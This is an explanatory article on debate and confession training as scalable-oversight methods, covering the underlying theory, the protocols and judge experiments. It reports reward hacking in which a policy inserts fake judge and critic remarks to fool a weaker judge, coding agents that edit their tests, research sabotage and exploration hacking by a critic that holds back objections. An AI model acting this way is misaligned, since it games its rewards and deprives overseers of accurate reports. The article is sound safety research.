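# Debate and Confessions: Training AI Models Through Interaction

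## What does it mean to train models that interact, and why do it for safety?

In debate training and confession training, an AI language model plays more than one role, and what it writes in one role affects another. In debate, one copy of the model answers a question, a second copy attacks the answer, and a judge, usually a weaker model, decides how to split the reward between them. In confession training, the model answers, then reports on whether the answer did what it was supposed to do, and earns a separate reward for the report's honesty. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) set out confession training. Both methods respond to a weakness in ordinary training, which rewards answers that look good to whoever is scoring them.

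### Reinforcement learning on a language model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) starts with the example of a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. It reads the temperature, turns the heater on or off, and gets a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it chooses at random. Over many attempts, training makes the actions that earned points more likely, until the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The policy is the rule that turns a temperature into an action, and an episode is one complete attempt, ending in a reward.

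For a language model, the policy is the model itself, seen as a rule for producing text from text. An episode is usually one prompt and one response, with a single reward for the whole response. The policy is competent from the start because it has already learned from a great deal of text. Training has the model generate responses, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring responses more likely. The adjustment depends only on the score, regardless of why a response received it.

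So the source of the score matters a lot. For mathematics and code, the score can come from a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code, a method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR. RLVR works only where a program can check the output, and even there, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that the check usually captures a narrow notion of quality. The alternative that matters here is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, in which another model, called the judge, reads the response and its verdict is the reward.

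The case for using model judges is practical. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post accompanying a Google DeepMind paper of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that most of what people want from AI systems is "fuzzy". For example, a coding agent should write code that is maintainable as well as code that passes the tests. People cannot read and score attempts that run to millions of tokens (word fragments) fast enough to train on them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI companies to use each generation of models to supply the rewards for the next.

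### One player and a judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) contains a question that shows what can go wrong. A boss gives a secretary nine letters to type during the day, in the order 1 to 9, putting each new letter on top of the pile. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 is already done. How many after-lunch typing orders are possible?

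The answer is 704. Any subset of letters 1 to 7 may still be on the pile after lunch, and the secretary will type those letters in descending order. Letter 9 may have been typed before lunch, may still be on the pile, or may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the order or be absent, giving k + 2 possible orders. For instance, if letters 2 and 5 remain, the orders are 9-5-2, 5-9-2, 5-2-9 and 5-2. Adding k + 2 over all 128 subsets gives 704.

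Kenton and colleagues were training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with frozen weights. More than halfway through training, the model answered 128 to the letter problem. It had assumed that letter 9 always arrives straight after letter 8 and goes out first, so it only counted the subsets. It surrounded this argument with remarks written as if by a critic who could find no flaws and a judge who found the logic clean, and it said several times that the answer was correct. The actual judge restated the steps, called the reasoning sound and accepted the answer.

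That episode used the simplest arrangement. The proposer, which gives and defends an answer, reads the question, reasons in private and writes a visible solution. The judge reads the question and the visible solution. Kenton and colleagues sampled the judge's verdict eight times and gave the proposer a reward r, equal to the fraction of the eight votes in its favour. This calculation doesn't use the correct answer, 704. The researchers had reference answers for their questions, but under RLAIF they used them only to measure what was happening.

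### Reward hacking

Earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking. When it works by exploiting a judge's errors, it is judge hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term covers whatever the judge systematically overrates, such as length, flattery or a confident claim to be right. Unlike noise, which mostly cancels over many episodes, bias persists, and a policy can raise its score through bias just as well as through quality. Reward hacking, on this account, is the policy learning to raise its score through bias. In DeepMind's one-player runs, as expected, the judge's reward kept climbing while the policy's accuracy on unseen questions rose and then fell. By the time training was 30% complete,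 about 90% of the proposer's responses contained text impersonating the judge or a critic.

A policy can exploit a flaw in its judge only after stumbling on it. Some judges, for example, accept a solution consisting of a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". For each such pattern, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often the policy produced it by how often the judge wrongly accepted it, and called the product the pattern's exposure. Of their 36 main training runs, 12 ended in exploitation, and in all 12 the first pattern the policy exploited was the one with the highest exposure. This result calls for a little caution because the policy was a small model that almost never produced these patterns unprompted. The researchers fine-tuned it beforehand to produce them, and control runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation in 300 training steps.

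They also found that exploitation occurred only on problems the policy could seldom solve, which bears on hard questions like the one about the letters. The training algorithm scored responses in groups of eight and reinforced each according to how far its score exceeded the group's average. If the judge accepts a fraction q of the group, each accepted response gets a weight of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), which is about 2.5 when it is the only one accepted and about 0.5 when six of the eight are. A trick that fools the judge can therefore get a much larger weight on a hard problem, where it may be the only accepted response, than on an easy one, where many correct solutions are accepted too.

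### Why a weaker judge makes it worse

A judge that could solve the letters problem would see that 128 is wrong, however confident the explanation. Otherwise, the judge has to rely on the explanation, which is what training optimises. In the DeepMind experiments, the judge solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The policy began slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a gap opened during training even though the judge never changed. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its verdicts to under fifty words, the one-player policy hacked it sooner.

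A judge that is weaker on ordinary answers can still be harder to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with the model its developers had fine-tuned to make it. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% versus 93.3%), but it accepted the lone "{" on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. The judge's errors on the outputs a policy reaches during training seem to be what matters, and average accuracy is a poor guide to them.

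Flawed rewards could also make a model unsafe. Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of a coding agent that finds it can edit the tests it is supposed to pass. They argue that if training rewards this often enough, the agent could become more willing in general to treat the ends as justifying the means. They also suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find flaws in it unless something in the training process counteracts this.

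### Scalable oversight and interaction

In 2018, Irving and colleagues described the general problem in terms of how hard tasks are for a person to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and a model can learn these by imitation. For others, such as a robot doing a backflip, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise when it is done well, so their judgement can serve as the reward. In the hardest tasks, a person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker supervisor correctly train or check a stronger model on such tasks.

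Debate and confessions both get the missing help from the model being trained. A model that can write a misleading solution may also be able to point out where the solution misleads, and this ability should grow as the model improves. Using this ability means training the model in at least two interacting roles, where one role's input or reward depends on another role's output. Training one player with a frozen judge does not qualify, because training changes only one role.

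The phrase "multi-agent debate" usually refers to a way of getting better answers from a model that has already been trained. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds, normally ending in agreement. In their experiments, this raised accuracy on arithmetic from 67% for a single answer to 82%. Unlike debate used for training, this procedure doesn't change the model, and no copy gains when another loses.

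Later work has been less favorable to debate at inference time. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found across seven benchmarks that majority voting alone accounts for most of the gain. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 small models. Debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points where there was room to improve, but it tied with or lost to a plain vote over the same number of independent answers, while using 3.4 times as many tokens. These results are weak evidence about debate as a training method, which aims to produce a more accurate reward. After debate training, Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic.

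### Adding a critic

In the basic debate protocol (the rules of the training game), the proposer writes a solution as before. The critic then reads the question and the visible solution and writes a short critique. The judge reads the question, solution and critique before voting. If the proposer's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r. For example, if six of eight votes favor the proposer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. In a longer version, the proposer also writes a rebuttal, which gets the same reward r. The papers often call the two roles Alice and Bob.

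One network plays both roles under different prompts, so the two roles share weights. Training a model against itself in this way is called self-play. Irving and colleagues took the idea from board games. The program AlphaZero plays Go far better than people do, so a novice cannot tell whether one of its moves is good. But another copy can supply the best reply, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game ends and the novice only has to count the score.

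In the letters problem, a critic could object to the answer 128 in one sentence by pointing out that the boss might deliver letter 9 late in the afternoon, after the secretary has typed some of the others. The judge can check that objection without being able to work out the correct answer, 704. However, the same rule also rewards the critic for talking the judge out of a correct answer. The hope that true objections are easier to defend than false ones needs a separate argument.

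### Adding a confession

In confession training, after the model answers, a system message (an instruction from the developer, separate from the user's request) asks it to report what the answer was supposed to achieve, whether it achieved each item, and any doubts or judgement calls. A separate model, the confession grader, scores the report for honesty and completeness. That score is used only to reward the report, so it doesn't change the reward for the answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in, collect a reward for doing so and still keep whatever it gained by misbehaving.

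Suppose the policy had to confess after answering 128. It might honestly admit that its solution assumed, without justification, that letter 9 arrives at once, and that it included remarks written to look like the judge's. The grader would reward that admission without taking away the undeserved reward for the answer. If the policy believed 128 was correct, it would honestly report no problems. A confession can only reveal what the model recognises about its own work, whereas a critic has a reason to search for errors that the proposer missed.

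Confession training counts as interaction because it rewards a model's answer and its confession separately, and the confession reports on the answer. There is no opponent, though, and the confession usually comes in the same conversation as the answer, with access to the reasoning behind it.

| Arrangement | Trained role | What it sees | What it is paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player and a judge | Proposer | The question | r, the share of judge votes accepting the answer |
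| Proposer, critic and judge | Proposer | The question (and the critique, if there is a rebuttal) | r |
| | Critic | The question and the visible solution | 1 − r |
| Answer, confession and confession grader | Answer | The request | The usual task reward, whatever the confession admits |
| | Confession | The request, the answer and the reasoning behind it | Honesty, as scored by the confession grader |

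In debate, each role depends on the other. The critic needs the proposer's text to work on, and each side's gain is the other's loss. In confession training, the confession depends on the answer, but it doesn't affect the answer's reward. In both methods, the roles also affect each other through shared weights, since every update that makes the model a better critic or a franker confessor also changes the network that writes the next answer.

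## Why should honest arguments win a debate?

Debate rewards whichever side persuades the judge, so it trains a model to be honest only if honest arguments tend to win. Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and supported the claim with a theorem and a small experiment on images. In 2020, debates between people revealed a kind of false argument that is easy to make and very hard to refute. Much of the theoretical work on debate since then has tried to deal with it.

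### The original game

In the 2018 version, both debaters see a question and each gives an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing. As in the basic protocol, the game is zero-sum, so one side gains what the other loses. Neither debater is assigned the false side, so both can argue for the truth.

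Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate goes on until one side can't say anything more that would change the judge's mind. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because a debater who switches to a new argument concedes the old one. If both sides play well, the one line of argument they follow is evidence about all the others they could have followed.

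The hope is that both debaters will be honest at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, a liar facing a good opponent loses and would do better by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that no theory guarantees training will reach such an equilibrium.

### Splitting a claim until the judge can check it

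The vacation debate is short because the judge can understand every statement in it. Debaters have to break larger claims down. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version, the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The answer is 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but the proposer claims 7. The rules require the proposer to split the range in half and give a count for each half. The critic then picks the half whose count it thinks is wrong, and the proposer splits that one.

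| Range in dispute | Proposer's count | True count | Proposer's split | Critic challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge now checks whether 15 is prime, sees that it is 3 × 5, and rules against the proposer. The two counts must add up to the one before, so if the total is false, at least one of them must be false too. The judge only has to add small numbers and check one number at the end. Each round halves the range, so a dispute over 2^1000 numbers takes only 1,000 rounds. A proposer who starts with the true count can answer truthfully in every round, which leaves the critic no false count to challenge.

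But the critic has to know which half is wrong. That is easy for 16 numbers, but for 2^1000 numbers, the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2^500 steps, more than any computer could carry out.

### What the complexity result shows

Irving and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require. In their model, the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Theorists usually treat such algorithms as feasible to run. On its own, the judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one debater supplies an explanation for the judge to check, the judge can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to verify. With two debaters and a polynomial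 number of turns, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes counting primes and perfect play in board games of limited length.

The proof uses the fact that any problem in PSPACE can be written as a statement that there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on, such that a quick final check succeeds. The proposer chooses the moves, the critic chooses the replies, and the judge runs the final check. The proposer always has a winning move if the statement is true, and the critic always has a winning reply if it is false.

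The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which for the hardest of these problems takes unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes in the final check. The halving method also has trouble with simulations that include random steps, because a dishonest proposer could choose outcomes for those steps that each look plausible but together are extremely unlikely.

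Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy. People differ from the theorem's judge: a person may hold on to a false belief whatever the critic says, and many real judgements require weighing several lines of evidence together, while a debate follows only one. So the theorem is a reason to think that a weak judge can, in principle, supervise much stronger debaters, but it doesn't establish that a human judge could.

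### The pixel experiment

The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. After Irving and colleagues trained it on randomly chosen non-black pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four.

Next, two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false digit that it had named in advance. For each image, the researchers ran the debate with all nine possible lies and counted a loss for the honest debater if any lie succeeded. Even so, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and could win by getting the judge to pick any wrong one, the honest debater's win rate fell to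 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

These numbers show that evidence chosen half by an honest debater and half by a hostile one can be much better than random evidence. They are weaker evidence about language models, which can easily make false statements, whereas these debaters could not fake a pixel. A search program, rather than a trained model, chose each move by trying 10,000 continuations against the judge. The debaters also knew more than the judge, which is different from reasoning better.

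An honest debater can lose if the rules exclude the evidence it needs to refute a lie. In the digit experiment, most of the lies that worked were claims that the image showed an 8 or a 9, and Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules caused this. Debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest one couldn't refute an 8 by pointing to a black spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

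*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates, many of them about physics problems, in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a dishonest debater could make a vague statement and later decide what it meant. The researchers countered this with cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know what was said afterwards. They found no remedy for one tactic, which they called the obfuscated argument. This is a long argument for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater can tell which.

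Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose the proposer claims that the number has no prime factors, then splits this into the claims that it has none below some value X and none above it. The critic knows that at least one of these is false but would have to factor the number to know which. The debate then proceeds like the prime-counting one, except that the critic can only guess. After many splits, a guessing critic almost always ends up challenging a true statement, and the proposer wins.

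The critic could tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest critic could say the same about a long, correct argument. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument in which one side says a flaw is unlikely, the other says it is likely, and nearly every step anyone checks is correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 would cause trouble, because an honest debater could explain why factoring is so much harder than checking the proof behind the fast test. They worried more about the physics debates. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, and it would look like an honest argument. In their recipe, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about even odds of being true if its answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim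 is true and that it supports the answer. After many repetitions, a debater defending a false answer has many false premises to argue from.

This undermines the PSPACE result, which assumes that the critic can always find the false part. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, when debaters have limited power, a judge can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would expose a flaw. Random checks would do so if the argument is short, or if its conclusion fails only when many steps are wrong. Three later protocols work within this limit.

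### Writing out the whole argument

One response is to stop splitting claims into subclaims. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the proposer writes out the entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The critic names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The critic can find flaws that an unexamined subclaim would have concealed, because it can go through the steps one by one and predict how a person would judge each.

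"Doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge need only limited effort. The honest side wins by doing work roughly proportional to the length of the full argument, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning that the honest side's prescribed strategy works whatever the opponent does.

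This protocol would need no stability condition if people always gave the same answer to the same question. To allow for disagreement, a second version has the proposer state how likely a person is to answer yes. For example, in a review of studies on caffeine and learning, the proposer might say there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a particular study flawed. If the critic objects, the judge polls people and checks whether the share who find the study flawed is close enough to 3/4.

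Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long argument, so this version requires the argument to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if no single probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most about Kδ. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves effort only when K is small compared with the square root of the argument's length. The correct side wins at least 60% of the time, and judges can raise this by repeating the debate and taking the majority result.

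The main drawback is that the full argument has to exist and be short enough to write down, which splitting claims was meant to make unnecessary. A coding agent, for example, would have to document why every piece of its code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of a computation that a person can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the version a model can judge is short.

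### Letting the critic be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, bring back splitting but no longer require the critic to find the flaw. The critic only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. In their terms, the proposer is the "prover" and the critic is the "estimator". The debate goes like this:

1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question, and the critic gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The proposer gets a small payment if its answer matches a random draw from that probability.
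2. The proposer says whether the critic's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the subclaims. Together, these imply a new value for the larger claim.
4. If the new value differs from the old one in the direction the proposer predicted, the proposer gains points in proportion to the gap and the critic loses as many. If the difference goes the other way, the critic gains.
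5. The proposer picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it. At the last level, human judgement takes the place of the critic's new estimates.

In a simplified version of the RSA example, the proposer splits the possible range of the smaller factor into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains it. If neither debater has any idea where the factor is, and each interval is equally likely, the critic can give each one a 10% chance. If the proposer then picks an interval and bets that 10% is too high, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing from a flaw that it can't locate itself.

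An honest proposer can earn a reward whether the critic's first estimate is accurate or badly wrong. If it is accurate, the proposer receives the opening reward. If it is badly wrong, the critic must eventually switch to accurate numbers or face human judgement at the last level, and the proposer can gain points from the inconsistency. The points at stake grow each round, so this late gain outweighs earlier losses.

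This reasoning works only if the argument is stable. Otherwise, the critic could support a badly wrong estimate with many subclaim estimates that are each only slightly wrong, leaving almost no gap for the proposer to exploit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

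A small ρ therefore means a robust argument. Suppose a claim about a drug depends on whether most studies support it, and two thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. An argument with 50 steps that fails if any one step fails has ρ = 50. An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this by using the separate probability of each subclaim.

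The guarantee has two parts. First, an honest proposer earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any critic, where d is the depth of the splitting, if its splits are stable and it can answer every subclaim. Second, for any proposer strategy, there is a critic that limits the proposer's average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the proposer answers correctly. This critic needs more computing power than the proposer, by a factor that includes 8^q, where q is the number of subclaims per split. That term is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten, so each split has to be small. The proof constructs the critic using the true answers, so it shows that a suitable critic exists but doesn't provide a way to train one.

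The equilibrium here is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the proposer commits to a strategy and the critic picks its best reply. If the required conditions hold on all but a small enough share of questions, then at every approximate equilibrium of this kind the proposer is right with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a chosen error level. This probability is an average over questions, so the proposer could still be wrong on a few of them. A critic that beats one dishonest proposer may lose to another, so researchers training real models have to keep the critic adapted to the current proposer.

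An honest proposer that has only fragile arguments also loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as safe, because the protocol rejects the argument rather than accepting a false one. They suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, which tend to be fragile in this sense, and keeping debate for fuzzier ones. Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell honest fragile arguments from dishonest ones, but prover-estimator debate makes obfuscation a losing strategy by rejecting both.

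### Checking fragile arguments at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents the latest protocol, which covers the same class of problems with simpler rules. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and answers each one. Both sides agree in advance on how to combine the answers, for instance by majority vote. The critic first calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If the sensitivity is above a set limit ρ, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random and the process repeats. At the end, the judge checks a single claim.

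Suppose the proposer needs to show that a majority of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and claims that 66 do. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 claims must be wrong. A critic that checks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of finding a false claim. If the proposer had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single error could overturn the majority, and a random check might have only a 1/50 chance of finding it. Under a limit of ρ = 4, the proposer would lose for relying on such a narrow margin.

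The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. The critic gives each subclaim a weight so that every set of errors that could reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. If the critic uses the weights with this smallest sum and picks subclaims in proportion to them, it has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is false. When the conclusion depends on what a majority of papers support, the critic picks evenly among the supporting papers. The measure is equivalent to the ρ-stability of prover-estimator debate.

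Over d levels of splitting, a single debate catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so about 300 debates would catch a wrong answer more than 99% of the time. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims at the bottom level.

The guarantee holds for every individual question. An honest proposer with suitable arguments always wins, and the critic's method works against any dishonest proposer, so honesty is again a dominant strategy. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than a Stackelberg equilibrium. That seems plausible because the critic's best method no longer depends on how the proposer behaves. However, if each debate catches only 1 in 64 lies, the reward could still be a weak signal to learn from.

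| Protocol | What the critic does | What the honest side needs | Where the guarantee holds | Type of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Finds the false part | Unlimited computing power | Every question | Optimal play by both sides |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Finds a wrong step in a full written argument | An argument short enough to write out, and K-Lipschitz if people's answers vary | Every question | Dominant strategies |
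| Prover-estimator debate | Estimates how likely each subclaim is | ρ-stable splits with subclaims the proposer can answer | On average over questions | Stackelberg, with the proposer leading |
| Sensitivity-based debate | Measures sensitivity, then picks a subclaim at random | Splits with sensitivity at most ρ and subclaims the proposer can answer | Every question | Dominant strategies |

The critic in the new protocol doesn't need to know anything about the subject, because it only measures the structure of the argument and picks at random. A short program could do this. Barnes and Christiano similarly concluded in 2020 that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose its flaws. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) does without the second debater. One of its methods works when the result wouldn't change if a small fraction of the human judgements were wrong.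 Li and colleagues show that this condition is a special case of low sensitivity.

Li and colleagues also proved that protocols of this kind can't do much better. If even the best split has sensitivity ρ at every level, the critic and judge together must consult human judgement about ρ^d times to find a flaw reliably. This total includes the critic's own predictions of what a person would say. The proof treats human judgement as a black box that debaters can query but not inspect. A protocol would have to relax that assumption to beat the bound, and nobody has a convincing way to do so for people. Fragile arguments therefore look like a lasting limit on debate, at least in the form theorists have studied.

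### From winning debates to a safe system

A theorem about a game doesn't show that a trained model is safe to use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, set out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the system is an AI agent that does research for its developer in a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works for perhaps twelve hours and sends back a research paper, and then the developer resets the datacentre. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research by reporting false results.

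The case depends on four claims:

1. Training has brought the model to an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, so neither role could do much better with any other strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the model gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small during deployment, because training continues.
4. In this setting, so few errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

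The theorems bear most directly on the second claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' result on Stackelberg equilibria states almost exactly this claim, but only on average over questions, and the 2026 protocol strengthens it to hold for every question. But Buhl and colleagues imagine a process, far too impractical to carry out, that explores every possible argument and counterargument and asks for a human judgement at the end of each line. They use it to split the claim into two parts, first that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process would, and second that the process would give true answers.

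The theorems support only the first part, because they treat human judgement as the standard of truth. If people share a bias about some type of question, even a perfect protocol will reproduce it. A debater might also use one word in two senses in different branches, so that every branch looks fine but the whole argument fails. And a good researcher may know from experience that an experiment is a bad idea without being able to defend this step by step. It is also unclear whether research questions usually have stable arguments, and in 2025 Buhl and colleagues had no evidence that they do. Researchers can measure stability with the sensitivity test, but only for arguments with an agreed rule for combining subclaims, which many research arguments lack.

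The first claim has less support. The theorems show that good strategies exist and how much computing power they need, but not that ordinary training will find them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a developer could monitor the proposer's average reward, which should fall below a known level if the proposer is often wrong. This works only if the critic plays well. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them. A critic that held back its best objections would leave a dishonest proposer with a high reward. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to rule this out and call it a major gap. A critic that only follows the 2026 sampling rule has no objections to hold back, so running that rule as fixed code would remove this worry about the critic, though the proposer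 could still fail to explore.

The third claim depends on how the developer runs the system. In the sketch, the developer continues to use debates to assess the agent's answers and actions during deployment, and regularly retrains the model on the results. No theorem about debate shows that this happens often enough to keep up with changes in the work.

The fourth claim is about the setting. Buhl and colleagues assume that any errors will fall where they do the most damage, and argue that sabotage would still take more bad actions than the agent could get past the checks. The developer would accept a paper only if it passed several separate debates. An average-case theorem fits this assumption poorly because it allows errors to cluster on the questions that matter most. The 2026 guarantee would help with errors caused by weak debaters, but errors in human judgement could still cluster. Buhl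 and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument this way.

Their sketch also defines honesty as giving correct answers, which leaves out some ways a debate could do harm. A paper could contain only true statements and still mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that even when debaters answer honestly and follow every rule, the transcript can reveal information it shouldn't.

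## When does a weaker judge gain from hearing a debate?

In debate training, the judge's verdict is the reward. If reading a critique doesn't make the judge more accurate, the critic takes extra compute without improving what the policy learns. Before training anything, researchers can check whether critiques help by prompting existing models, or hiring people, to argue about questions with known answers and counting how often the judge gets the verdict right. These experiments need few resources, but the debaters haven't practiced against the judge. Training might teach them to raise better objections, or it might teach critics to mislead the judge. Improving the judge's accuracy is therefore necessary for useful debate training, but not sufficient.

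The results also depend on what researchers compare debate with. The simplest baseline is the judge answering alone. Another is consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single consultant. Many experiments assign the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy a weak baseline. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it prefers, which is closer to one-player training.

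### Debates about a text the judge can't read

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard reading questions about stories of around 5,000 words. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to each question, with supporting quotations. Judges then had 90 seconds to look at the story, the arguments and the quotations. They did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments and gave judges five minutes. With a mild incentive to abstain when unsure, judges chose the right answer 72.2% of the time with the arguments and 74.8% without them. The difference was not significant.

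*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gave the judge no access to the story. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could read it and reveal short verified quotations. Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with an assigned consultant. With GPT-4 arguing instead of people, accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with a consultant, so the advantage of debate disappeared. One reason was that GPT-4 consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants.

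AI debaters did better a year later. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported that AI judges were 76% accurate with debate and 48% without it, while human judges were 88% accurate with debate and 60% without it. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

In all these successful experiments, the debaters could see something the judge couldn't. A debate can help such a judge just by showing it the relevant passage. But the judge in the letters problem could see the whole question and solution and still accepted a wrong answer.

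### Debates about a question the judge can see

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both situations on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science questions and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides in front of four judges of different strengths. Judges did better with debate than with assigned consultancy on every type of task. When the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than when answering alone. Giving the judge the text worked better than debate.

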